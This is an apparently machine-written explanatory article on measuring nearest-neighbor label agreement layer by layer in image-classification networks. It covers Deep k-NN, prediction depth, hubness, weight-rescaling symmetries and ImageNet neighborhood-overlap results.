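# Neighbor label agreement across the layers of a neural network, and what it shows about decisions

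## How neighbor labels are read at each layer

To measure neighbor label agreement in a trained neural network, researchers find the training examples that most resemble a new input at one layer and calculate what fraction of them carry a given label. Repeating this at successive layers gives a series of numbers for each input. The network itself does not search for neighbors, so it takes separate evidence to connect these numbers with its decision. Several groups have treated the series as a trace of how the network reaches its answer. For example, if a photograph's neighbors are a mixture of cats, dogs and frogs at early layers and only dogs at later ones, the network seems to be settling on "dog". Most results from before 2025 come from image classifiers that are very small by the standards of 2026.

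### Layers, representations and distance

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier passes the input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. For an image, the first list holds the pixel values. The last list holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm runs many labeled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the labels. The weights stay fixed after training.

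The list of numbers that a layer outputs for an input is the input's representation at that layer. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. A layer with 2,048 outputs locates each input in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where the usual formula for the distance between two points a and b still works:

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-b_j)^2}$$

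This is Euclidean distance. Some researchers instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two points from the origin and ignores their distance from it. The choice can change which examples count as neighbors. For the point (1, 1), Euclidean distance ranks (1, 0) as nearer than (3, 3), while cosine similarity ranks (3, 3) first because it lies in the same direction.

Once there is a distance, one can classify new inputs by comparison with stored ones. The k-nearest-neighbor method, k-NN for short, finds the k labeled examples closest to a new input and predicts their most common label. The formal definition in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) orders the examples by increasing distance, writes $y_{\pi(m)}$ for the label of the m-th nearest, and takes

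$$\arg\max_{c} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{y_{\pi(m)} = c\}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the neighbors with label c, and the formula picks the class with the highest count. That class does not need a majority. With ten neighbors and three classes, four votes are enough if the other six split evenly. Tied votes and equal distances each need their own rule. According to *Nearest Neighbors*, the guide in the widely used software library scikit-learn, if two candidates for the last place are equally far away but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. According to the same guide, a larger k suppresses noise but blurs the boundaries between classes.

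### A vote at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed running this search inside a trained network, once per layer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run every training example through the finished network and store its representation at each layer, together with its label.
2. Run the new input through the same network and record its representation at each layer.
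3. At each layer, find the k stored representations closest to that of the new input.
4. Collect the labels of those k training examples, keeping repeats.

For each input, a network with eight layers and k = 75 yields eight lists of 75 neighbor labels. Reading these labels doesn't change the network. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst describe each layer's output as a snapshot of the logic the network followed, and they take uniform labels among the neighbors as a sign that the training data support the prediction.

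The search can take a lot of computation, since the first layers in Papernot and McDaniel's networks output tens of thousands of numbers per image. They used cosine similarity and an approximate search method, locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts points into bins so that similar points tend to share one. It then looks for neighbors only among the points that share a bin with the new input. Exact search is feasible for small data sets. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), an analysis that starts from all pairwise distances among 50,000 small photographs took two minutes on a 12-core processor.

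Papernot and McDaniel hoped the method would help detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that the network misclassifies them. They argued that a misclassified input starts out in the correct class, so some layer must have moved its representation toward the wrong one. A change in the neighbors' labels between lower and higher layers would then reveal the misprediction. Their experiments partly supported this. But even an unaltered input can start with neighbors from the wrong class, which weakens the premise. For example, the photographs nearest to a cat photograph in raw pixels may well show something else, because pixel distance depends on background and brightness as much as on the animal.

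### Agreement, distinct labels and prediction depth

Let $N_\lambda(x)$ be the set of k training examples nearest to input x at layer λ, and let $y_i$ be the label of training example i. The neighbor label agreement of x with a class c at that layer is

$$A_\lambda(x,c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_\lambda(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = c\}$$

The class c is the reference label, usually either the true label y or the network's final prediction ŷ. $A_\lambda(x,y)$ measures agreement with the truth, and $A_\lambda(x,ŷ)$ measures agreement with the prediction. Either one, listed layer by layer, is an agreement profile of the input.

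A cruder quantity needs no reference at all, the number of distinct labels among the neighbors:

$$D_\lambda(x) = \left|\{y_i : i \in N_\lambda(x)\}\right|$$

Papernot and McDaniel plotted the number of different labels among the neighbors at each layer for ordinary and adversarial images of traffic signs. This count is easy to read, but it doesn't show how many neighbors have each label. For example, it is 2 for nine dogs and one cat, and also for five dogs and five cats.

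Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reduced the whole trace to one number, the prediction depth. Write $v_\lambda(x)$ for the k-NN vote at layer λ, meaning the most common label in $N_\lambda(x)$. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later vote equals the network's final prediction:

$$PD(x) = \min\{\ell : v_\lambda(x) = ŷ \text{ for every } \lambda \ge \ell\}$$

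Prediction depth was proposed as a measure of how hard an example is for a network, and was reported to correlate with accuracy. The raw input counts as layer 0, so an image has depth 0 if the vote among its nearest neighbors in raw pixels, and every later vote, matches the network's prediction. The last vote comes after the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. If that vote differs from the prediction, the image has no prediction depth, which happened for fewer than one image in 10,000.

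Baldock and colleagues used k = 30 neighbors. In one network, they found that the average accuracy of the votes hardly differed between k = 3, 10 and 30, though an individual image with a close vote can still change its depth when k changes. Within a layer, votes were less accurate just after the function that sets negative numbers to zero than just before it, and the team searched for neighbors before it.

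### A worked example

In an invented example, a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog. The classes are cat, dog and frog, and someone runs the neighbor search with k = 10 at five checkpoints along the network.

| Checkpoint | Cat / dog / frog | Vote | Agreement with true label (cat) | Agreement with prediction (dog) | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 3 / 4 | frog | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
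| 2 | 5 / 3 / 2 | cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 / 5 / 1 | dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 / 8 / 0 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 / 10 / 0 | dog | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

To find the prediction depth, start at the last checkpoint and walk back for as long as the vote is "dog". The fifth, fourth and third checkpoints qualify and the second does not, so the prediction depth is the third checkpoint. (If the first checkpoint were the raw image, Baldock and colleagues would give the third the number 2.)

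Papernot and McDaniel combined the same labels differently. For each candidate class j, they counted the neighbors across all layers whose label is not j and called the total nonconformity. Here it is 21 for dog, 36 for cat and 43 for frog, out of 50 neighbors, so dog has the most support. To judge whether a total is high, they compared it with the totals for labeled examples that they had kept out of training. Because the sum ignores the order of the layers, reversing the five rows would not change the totals, but the last vote would then be "frog" and the photograph would have no prediction depth.

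The two profiles show why every report of neighbor agreement has to name its reference label. Agreement with the true label rises briefly to 0.5 and then falls to zero, which looks like the network is moving away from the right class. Agreement with the predicted label never falls and ends at 1.0, so that profile alone would look like an ordinary image being classified confidently. When the network is in use, nobody knows the true label of a new input, so any warning sign has to be visible in the neighbors' labels without it.

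Baldock and colleagues had a simpler reason for using the prediction as their reference. When the network misclassifies a held-out image, the late votes settle on the wrong class, so a depth based on the true label would need a second rule for such cases. A more recent use of the measure shows a drawback of this choice. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) applied it to VGG16, an older image network design, which classified about 90% of a standard set of small test photographs correctly. They picked out photographs that the measure scored as hard because their neighbors disagreed with the prediction at layer after layer. Yet for many of the cats among them, the votes in the inner layers were consistently for "cat". Meng and colleagues suggest that such images may lie near the network's decision boundary, or that the network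 may not have learned them well enough.

Prediction depth has its own weakness, because one late change of vote overrides all the votes before it. If the neighbors at the fourth checkpoint had been 5 cats, 4 dogs and 1 frog, the vote there would be "cat", and the depth would move from the third checkpoint to the fifth. A second photograph with the votes dog, dog, dog, cat, dog would also have its depth at the fifth checkpoint, even though four of its five votes match the prediction. A photograph with the votes frog, cat, frog, cat, dog would have the same depth. Adding more checkpoints does not help, because a late mismatch overrides all the earlier matching votes, whether there are three or forty. A single neighbor can also be enough to change a vote, as at the third checkpoint in the table, where dog leads cat by five to four. A depth is therefore best read alongside the profile it came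 from.

### Leaving an example out of its own neighbors

Researchers often compute these quantities for the training examples too, for instance to find mislabeled ones. This can introduce an error because, according to the scikit-learn documentation, when the queries are the training set, each point's nearest neighbor is the point itself, at distance zero. Each example's own label is then counted among its neighbors' labels at every layer.

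With k = 1, leaving a training example in its own neighbor search makes agreement with the given label perfect at every layer, whatever the network has learned. With k = 10, it guarantees an agreement of at least 0.1 and can tip a close vote. If the cat photograph above were in the training set and stayed in the search, it would take the first of the ten places and push out the most distant neighbor. If that neighbor is a dog at the third checkpoint, the count there becomes 5 / 4 / 1, the vote becomes "cat", and the depth moves to the fourth checkpoint. The distortion is most harmful for mislabeled examples, because the extra vote goes to the label in doubt.

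A training example can be counted as its own neighbor, which is avoided by searching for k + 1 neighbors and dropping the example itself. The example should be identified by its index in the data set, because an exact duplicate would also be at distance zero. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) uses this leave-one-out rule in a layer-by-layer classification with k = 3, where a self-vote would have been a third of the total. The definition by Baldock and colleagues covers both training and held-out images but does not specify whether a training image is left out of its own neighbors. At k = 30, a self-vote would be only one vote in thirty, but it can sometimes matter.

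### Present, displayed, used

A table of neighbor labels can lead readers to conclude that a layer contains information about the class, that the neighbors show it, and that the network uses it. But a layer can contain this information without the neighbors showing it, and the neighbors can show it without the network using it.

A layer's representation contains information about the class if some procedure can recover the class from it. Researchers commonly test for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, on one layer's representations. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with finding that these probes separate the classes better at deeper layers. It also describes an unsettled question about how powerful a probe should be. A probe's score reflects its own capacity as well as the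 information in the layer, so some researchers want the simplest probe possible. Others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present.

A probe can separate the classes at a layer where nearest neighbors still have mixed labels. In VGG16, Baldock and colleagues found that logistic regression, a linear method, completely separated the training images after the first convolution (the first filtering operation on the image), while k-NN votes stayed less accurate until the classes had formed tight clusters. Logistic regression had an advantage in that comparison because it had been trained on the images it separated. *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed in Task-Induced Implicit Neural Representation Weight Spaces?* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case. In its unusual setup, each image is stored as the weights of its own small network,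 and a larger network classifies those weights. Only about a quarter of the five nearest neighbors of each set of weights shared its class, yet the larger network classified roughly 60% of the images correctly from the same weights. In the larger network's late layers, neighbors agreed about half the time.

Guo and colleagues also trained the weights to cluster by class. On average across their configurations, neighbor agreement rose from 23.75% to 25.70% while accuracy fell from 61.65% to 59.24%. A matched comparison across random seeds confirmed the loss of accuracy but not the gain in agreement, so the evidence that the two moved in opposite directions is suggestive at most. Still, it counts against the assumption that higher neighbor agreement at a layer must help the network that uses that layer.

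Whether a network uses the information at a layer is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the representation and observing the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested a network that counts objects in simple images and keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's numbers with those from an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement flipped the answer.

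## What nearest-neighbor geometry can and cannot establish

If the neighbors at some layer predict the classes of held-out inputs better than chance, that layer contains information about the class, because the neighbors' vote recovers it. Poor agreement is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a linear rule can succeed where the neighbors are mixed. Rewriting a network can also change the neighbors without changing the outputs. Both facts follow from the distance formula, and small numerical examples can show them.

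### A signal lost among other numbers

Suppose that a layer outputs one number that is exactly +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and d further numbers that are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear rule that checks the sign of the first number never makes a mistake. The neighbor search does worse, because Euclidean distance counts every number equally. Each noise coordinate adds 2 to the squared distance between two representations on average, while the class coordinate adds 4 if the animals differ and nothing if they match:

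$$\text{mean of } \|a-b\|^2 = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{same class} \\ 2d+4 & \text{different class} \end{cases} \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{8d}$$

With 100 noise coordinates, squared distances within a class average 200 with a standard deviation of about 28, and a different class adds only 4. Nearest-neighbor votes can still be accurate, for two reasons. Nearest neighbors come from the extreme low end of the distances, where a gap of 4 has a larger effect on the share of same-class examples than it does near the average. Combining 30 slightly biased votes is also much more reliable than using one. With 1,000 training examples, roughly 60% of the neighbors share the input's class, and a vote with k = 30 is right about 88% of the time. Increasing the training set to 50,000 examples, without changing the layer, raises the vote's accuracy to about 98%.

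About 10,000 noise coordinates are enough to hide the signal. Squared distances within a class then average 20,000, with a standard deviation of 283. Even with 50,000 training examples, the neighbor vote is right only about 56% of the time, while the linear rule is still perfect. Early layers of image networks often output more than 10,000 numbers, though real outputs are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

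Baldock and colleagues found a gap between logistic regression and k-NN votes after VGG16's first convolution. This gap is consistent with the construction but supports it only weakly. That convolution outputs 65,536 numbers per image, more than the number of training images, so a linear method could easily fit the training labels even if its rule would not work on new images.

k-NN can even outperform a linear classifier on held-out images. *Neural Neighborhood Encoding for Classification* (2020) compared several simple classifiers, apparently on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, k-NN classified 31.65% of the test images correctly and logistic regression 28.37%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, k-NN reached 14.38% and logistic regression 7.65%. k-NN can separate classes that no flat boundary can, for example when one class forms a ring around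 another.

### The same outputs with different neighbors

Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10. Take one unit (one of the numbers a layer outputs), multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network gives the same output for every possible input. The distances at the layer itself have changed, as in this example with two units:

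| | Query | A | B | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (0.9, 1.6) | (0.3, 1.1) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Second unit × 10 | (1, 10) | (0.9, 16) | (0.3, 11) | 36.01 | 1.49 |

The nearest neighbor switches from A to B. If A is labeled "cat" and B is labeled "dog", a vote with k = 1 switches too, even though the network behaves identically.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) identifies three operations in networks with one hidden layer: rescaling units, adding units whose effects on the output cancel, and duplicating existing units. Duplication works for any activation function. Replacing a unit with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weights, increases the unit's contribution to every squared distance a hundredfold,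 just as multiplying its activation by 10 would.

Theiss and colleagues measured geometry by the similarities between a network's representations of a set of test inputs. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a wide enough ReLU network can keep its function while those similarities correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen pattern. By their formula, 434 extra units are enough for 30 inputs. The guarantee generally requires that the number of test inputs be at most one more than the number of values in each input. For small color photographs with 3,072 values, the limit is 3,073 images, so the guarantee doesn't cover a search through a full training set of 50,000.

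Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found a similar separation in networks without ReLUs. Robustness to noise in the weights tied the representation to the task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input did not.

Cosine similarity partly protects against this problem. In the example above, it ranks A first both before and after the rescaling, but it still depends on the units' relative scales. For the query (1, 1), the point (1, 1.5) is 11 degrees away and the point (1, 0.6) is 14 degrees away. Multiplying the first unit by 10 changes these angles to 2.8 and 2.3 degrees, which reverses the order.

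Normalization layers only partly limit how freely units can be rescaled. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each unit to a standard spread, then multiplies it by a learned factor. A unit's scale before this step is arbitrary because the normalization cancels it. Its scale afterwards is also arbitrary if a ReLU follows, because the next layer's weights can compensate. Layer and group normalization rescale many units by a shared amount, so rescaling a single unit before the step does alter the output, but each unit still gets its own learned factor afterwards. A researcher can instead divide every unit by its standard deviation over the training set before searching for neighbors. This cancels any rescaling exactly, but it does not cancel duplication, and it magnifies units that hardly vary. The VGG16 that Baldock and colleagues used had no batch normalization, so the rescaling trick applies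 to it directly, one channel at a time.

Rotating the whole space or multiplying every unit by the same number leaves neighborhood overlap unchanged, as Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) note in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, but an arbitrary linear transformation can alter it. Computational shortcuts can also change the distances. The tool built by Meng and colleagues computes prediction depth after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then uses an approximate search. In the cat-and-dog construction, the class coordinate has a variance of 1, like every noise coordinate, so this compression would be no more likely to keep it than any of the others.

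Training favors some of these equivalent networks over others, so a trained network's neighbors are not arbitrary. For instance, many training recipes penalize large weights, and rescaling by 10 raises the sum of squares of an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 from 2 to 100.01. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights leaves only one possible geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. In practice, Baldock and colleagues found similar prediction depths in networks trained from different random starting weights. Neighbor labels therefore reflect the training procedure as well as the function the network computes, and two networks with identical behavior can have different profiles.

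### Hubs

Random points in many dimensions tend to be at similar distances from one another. In a 300-dimensional simulation in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), most distances were close to 25 and none fell below 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbor, but a little noise is likely to change which one it is.

A related effect in high dimensions is that a few points, called hubs, become neighbors of a very large share of the others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbors of the rest. The average count must be five in any number of dimensions, but a few large values stretch the distribution further as dimensions are added. For normally distributed points, the skewness of the counts, which measures this stretch, was 0.118 in 3 dimensions,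 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

Hubs arise because some points lie closer to the center of the data than others. In many dimensions, two independent random points are almost at right angles as seen from the center, so by Pythagoras

$$\|x-y\|^2 \approx \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2$$

and a point with a small $\|x\|$ is relatively close to everything. In 100 dimensions, a point two standard deviations nearer the center than average has a mean squared distance to other points of about 173, compared with about 200 for a typical point. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points take their place.

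Doimo and colleagues took 300 photographs from each of 300 classes and found each one's 30 nearest neighbors at layers of ResNet152, a 152-layer image network. At a layer about a quarter of the way through, a single image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighborhoods, when the average is 30. Only 299 other photographs shared its class, so at least 75,364 of those neighborhoods belonged to photographs of a different class. Hubs like this one were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on nearly uniform backgrounds. If a photograph of a dog has a hub as a neighbor at an early layer, that does not show that the hub's class is a candidate for the network's answer.

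Hubs also affect some layers more than others. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubness correlated at 0.62 with the number of coordinates and at 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. In ResNet152, the intrinsic dimension peaked around the layer with the extreme hub. Low agreement at such a layer may therefore come partly from the shape of the data, and a difference in agreement between it and a later layer may reflect both that effect and the sorting of classes.

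Cosine similarity removed hubs from normally distributed data in experiments by Radovanović and colleagues, who did not expect this exception to matter in most practical settings. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain in *GICDM* that points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, but real representations are denser in some regions than in others, so projecting them onto a sphere does not remove the hubs. The three also found hubs in the embedding spaces that researchers now use to evaluate image generators.

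Corrections exist. One divides the distance between two points by a factor that depends on how close each is to its own neighbors:

$$d'(x_i,x_j) = \frac{d(x_i,x_j)}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbors, which tends to be small for hubs. Suppose a hub with μ = 8 lies at distance 10 from a query, and an ordinary point with μ = 10 lies at distance 10.5. Leaving out the query's own μ, which affects both equally, the corrected distances are 3.54 and 3.32, so the ordinary point ranks as nearer. Repeating this correction until the neighborhoods evened out reduced hubs most in all 17 combinations of data set and embedding that Salvy and colleagues tested. They also cite earlier comparisons in which corrections of this kind consistently made k-NN more accurate. The definition of prediction depth includes no such correction.

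### Chance, the choice of k and the place of measurement

If the classes are equally common and a layer contains no information about them, agreement with the true label averages one divided by the number of classes. This chance level is 0.5 for two classes, 0.1 for ten and about 0.003 for 300. Doimo and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.10 late in ResNet152, which is thirty times the chance level in their 300-class data but would equal chance on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When some classes are more common than others, the common ones have a higher chance level. Anyone comparing agreement across data sets should state the chance level or subtract it.

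Chance also affects prediction depth. Suppose the votes contain no information until some layer and match the prediction from then on. An uninformative vote matches by chance with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and each consecutive match leading up to that layer makes the depth one layer shallower. If the votes were independent, chance would reduce the depth by 1/(C − 1) layers on average, which is one layer for two classes and a ninth of a layer for ten. In a real network, successive layers share many neighbors, so chance matches tend to continue across more layers.

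A k-NN vote produces a leading class even when the neighbors' labels are random. With 30 neighbors and ten classes, that class typically gets five or six votes, so readers need the vote counts to tell a weak result from a strong one. Agreement for a single input is also imprecise. If each of 30 neighbors independently has a 50% chance of sharing the input's label, the measured agreement has a standard deviation of 0.09, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 between two layers may be noise. Averages over thousands of inputs are far more stable.

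This difference matters for the published checks on k. The check by Baldock and colleagues, for example, covered only average accuracies for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Doimo and colleagues set k = 30, a tenth of the number of images per class, and got similar curves over a wide range of values of k. With k = 300, they could no longer see the late rise in agreement clearly. A neighborhood of that size is as large as a whole class, so its agreement can be high only if nearly every member of the class lies closer than any image from another class.

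The same limit affects rare classes at ordinary values of k. If a class has only 20 training examples, a new member's agreement with k = 30 cannot exceed 0.67, however tightly the class clusters. If it has only ten, another class that fills the remaining twenty places wins the vote. An unusual input can therefore appear ambiguous simply because the training data contains few examples like it.

The results also depend on where in the network the votes are measured. Votes are less accurate just after a ReLU than just before it, plausibly because a ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and so erases the differences among them. Baldock and colleagues measured after each convolution in VGG16 but mostly after whole blocks of layers in ResNet18, so a depth of 5 refers to different amounts of computation in the two networks. To compare the networks, the team rescaled depths to run from 0 to 1.

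### Agreement that comes before any computation

When an image has a prediction depth of 0, a vote among its nearest neighbors already gives the network's answer before the network processes the image. This is common on easy data sets. Baldock and colleagues report that the large majority of images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, have a prediction depth of 0. In *Neural Neighborhood Encoding for Classification*, k-NN correctly classified 85.90% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST and 97.36% of those in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

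Baldock and colleagues interpret a low prediction depth to mean that the network has "effectively" made its prediction early. But if a photograph of a dog has a depth of 0 and we swap the final weights for "dog" and "cat", the network will answer "cat". The photograph's neighbors stay the same at every layer and still vote for "dog", so the photograph no longer has a prediction depth. The early votes were compatible with either answer, and the final weights determined which one the network gave. Early agreement shows that the input resembles training examples of one class. It can forecast the output well, because training normally makes the later layers give an input the label of the class it resembles, but the output still depends on those layers.

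### Does every error have a layer that caused it?

Papernot and McDaniel argued in 2018 that every error involves a layer that moved the input out of its correct class, because the input started in that class "by definition".

The phrase could mean that an input belongs to its class or that its nearest neighbors do. A photograph of a cat belongs to the class "cat" by definition, but whether its nearest neighbors in pixel space are also cats is an empirical question. The method needs the second claim to be true because it relies on neighbors' labels. The claim nearly holds for MNIST, one of the three data sets Papernot and McDaniel used, where fewer than 3% of test digits get a wrong vote if the k-NN figure above is for raw pixels. By the same source, about two thirds of test images would start with a wrong vote on CIFAR-10, and more than 85% would on CIFAR-100. For those images, there may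 be no layer that moved the representation out of the correct neighborhood, because it did not start there.

Baldock and colleagues found that some misclassified CIFAR-10 images had neighbors from the wrong class from the earliest layers onward, and the votes for that class grew steadily, as they do for the right class in easy images. Other errors fit the 2018 argument, with neighbors from the true class at first and from the wrong class later. So the argument describes one kind of failure, and a detector that relies on the neighbors' labels changing between layers will miss the other kind.

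If the first vote is right and the last is wrong, the vote must first switch away from the true class at some layer, but that layer may not have caused the error. In the rescaling example, one layer's vote changed from "cat" to "dog" while the network's outputs stayed the same. If the true class is "cat" but the network's answer and the later votes are "dog", rescaling makes the switch appear one layer earlier without changing the network's mistakes. Only an intervention can show whether a layer caused an error.

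The argument is stronger for adversarial examples if it doesn't refer to classes. An adversarial image has almost the same pixels as its original but gets a different prediction, so their representations must diverge somewhere in the network. This is true whatever the labels of their pixel neighbors. But the difference can grow a little at every layer, and Papernot and McDaniel describe successive layers gradually magnifying it. Measuring the difference also requires the original image, which a deployed detector does not have.

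## Dataset-wide measurements of when neighbors sort by class

Agreement for a single image is noisy, but an average over thousands of images can show at which layers a network usually brings images of the same class together. Doimo and colleagues measured this in 2020 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They took 300 photographs from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, or 90,000 photographs, and ran them through publicly available VGG and ResNet networks already trained on all 1,000 classes. They then found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance.

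Their measure, the neighborhood overlap, compares two layers. Let $A^l_{ij}$ be 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbors of image i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. For N images, the overlap between layers l and m is

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} A^l_{ij}\,A^m_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if j is a neighbor of i at both layers, so the formula gives the average fraction of neighbors that the two layers share. For example, if an image's three nearest neighbors are images 4, 9 and 17 at one layer and images 4, 17 and 30 at another, that image's fraction is 2/3.

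To compare a layer with the true labels, the same formula uses $A^{gt}_{ij}$ in place of $A^m_{ij}$, where $A^{gt}_{ij}$ is 1 if images i and j have the same true label (gt stands for "ground truth"). The result, $\chi_k^{l,gt}$, is the neighbor label agreement with the true label, averaged over all images.

### A late jump in ImageNet networks

In ResNet152, the overlap with the true classes was only 0.10 at layer 142. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, which dates from 2022 although it appeared online in 2025, gives the values that follow:

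| Layer | 142 | 145 | 148 | 151 | 153 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true classes | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.83 |

Most of the rise in neighbor label agreement occurs over nine of about 150 layers. All the images came from the network's training set, so the high values in the final layers partly reflect labels it had already fitted.

Before the jump, about 5% of the neighbors changed from one layer to the next, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half. This turnover did little to sort the neighbors by class. After layer 142, almost half of the neighbors changed in a single step.

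At layer 151, about 70% of an image's neighbors shared its class, but only 35% of its neighbors were still its neighbors at the output. The classes had largely formed by then, but the arrangement of images within and between them was still changing.

The other networks also showed a late rise. The thesis covers ten convolutional networks, including two more families, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. When Doimo plotted them on a common scale from input to output, the rise tended to be later and sharper in the deeper networks.

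Neighbors can change suddenly even when the information at each layer changes gradually. Doimo also trained linear probes on ResNet152, and their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly from layer to layer. The comparison is imperfect because the probes received each channel's average over all positions in the image, while the neighbor search used every position separately. Two photographs of the same dog breed can be far apart in the neighbor search because the dogs stand in different places.

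Doimo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each layer with the output, using a similarity measure with an adjustable range. When the measure counted only very close images, the similarity rose sharply near the end of the network, and widening the range made the rise more gradual. A related measure that covers the whole layout of the data rose steadily from the early layers. The jump therefore appears mainly in small neighborhoods.

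### Animals and objects separate before breeds

The large-scale layout changed earlier than the neighborhoods did. Doimo and colleagues studied this layout by looking for density peaks, which are regions crowded with images and separated by emptier ones. This method doesn't use the labels.

The raw pixels had two main peaks, roughly one for light images and one for dark ones. By layer 34, where hubs dominate the neighborhoods, only one peak remained. Two peaks appeared again at layer 97, one containing mostly animals and the other mostly artifacts (man-made objects). At layer 142, these two still held 97% of the images, but they broke up within a few layers. At layer 145, there were peaks for certain dogs, for spiders and their relatives, and for four-wheeled vehicles. By layer 152, there was about one peak per class.

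The early separation of animals from artifacts was only partial. Doimo and colleagues scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when clusters match a given grouping no better than chance and 1 when they match it exactly. The score for animals and artifacts reached 0.22. With two groups of equal size and two clusters of equal size, that score would mean each cluster was about 73% one kind. At the same layers, the score for the 300 individual classes was still about zero. The class score then rose to 0.55 as the two large peaks broke up.

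This order makes low agreement at the middle layers easier to interpret. If the 30 neighbors of a Samoyed photograph all show animals but none show Samoyeds, the photograph's agreement with its true label is 0. Its agreement would be 1 if the only labels were "animal" and "artifact". An agreement profile therefore depends on how finely the labels divide the data.

### Why small data sets look different

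By contrast, Baldock and colleagues found that many images in small data sets already had the right k-NN vote in the early layers. They tracked the accuracy of these votes through three much shallower networks. The average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Part of the contrast comes from the measures, since a vote can be correct without a majority. With 300 classes, six of 30 neighbors may be enough to decide the vote, which is an agreement of only 0.2. The votes in ResNet152 may therefore have become accurate well before the average agreement was high, and a plot of vote accuracy could rise earlier than the overlap does.

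The growth of the overlap also depends on the data. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet152 on smaller data sets and computed the same overlap. For MNIST, it was already about 0.78 in the raw pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. They then made the task harder by shrinking the digits and moving them to random positions, which lowered the starting value to about 0.17. For these altered digits and for CIFAR-10, the overlap began to grow around layer 34 and rose gradually. Only ImageNet produced a sharp jump after layer 142. Depth alone does not explain that jump, because the same 152-layer architecture sorted classes gradually on other data.

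Doimo and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of ImageNet, whose classes form a hierarchy with many levels. This is plausible given the order in which the peaks appeared, but the comparison does not separate the number of classes from the variety of the images, because ImageNet has more of both. The training also differed, since the team trained the networks for the small data sets itself and downloaded the one for ImageNet.

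The number of classes probably plays some part. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small photographs, and Baldock and colleagues found greater prediction depths with 100 classes than with ten. However, CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many examples per class, and the networks learned it less well. ResNet18 correctly classified 56% of test images in CIFAR-100, compared with 83% in CIFAR-10. The number of classes used in training may matter, rather than the number used in the measurement. When Doimo and colleagues repeated the ImageNet measurement with fewer classes and fewer images per class, the curve kept its shape.

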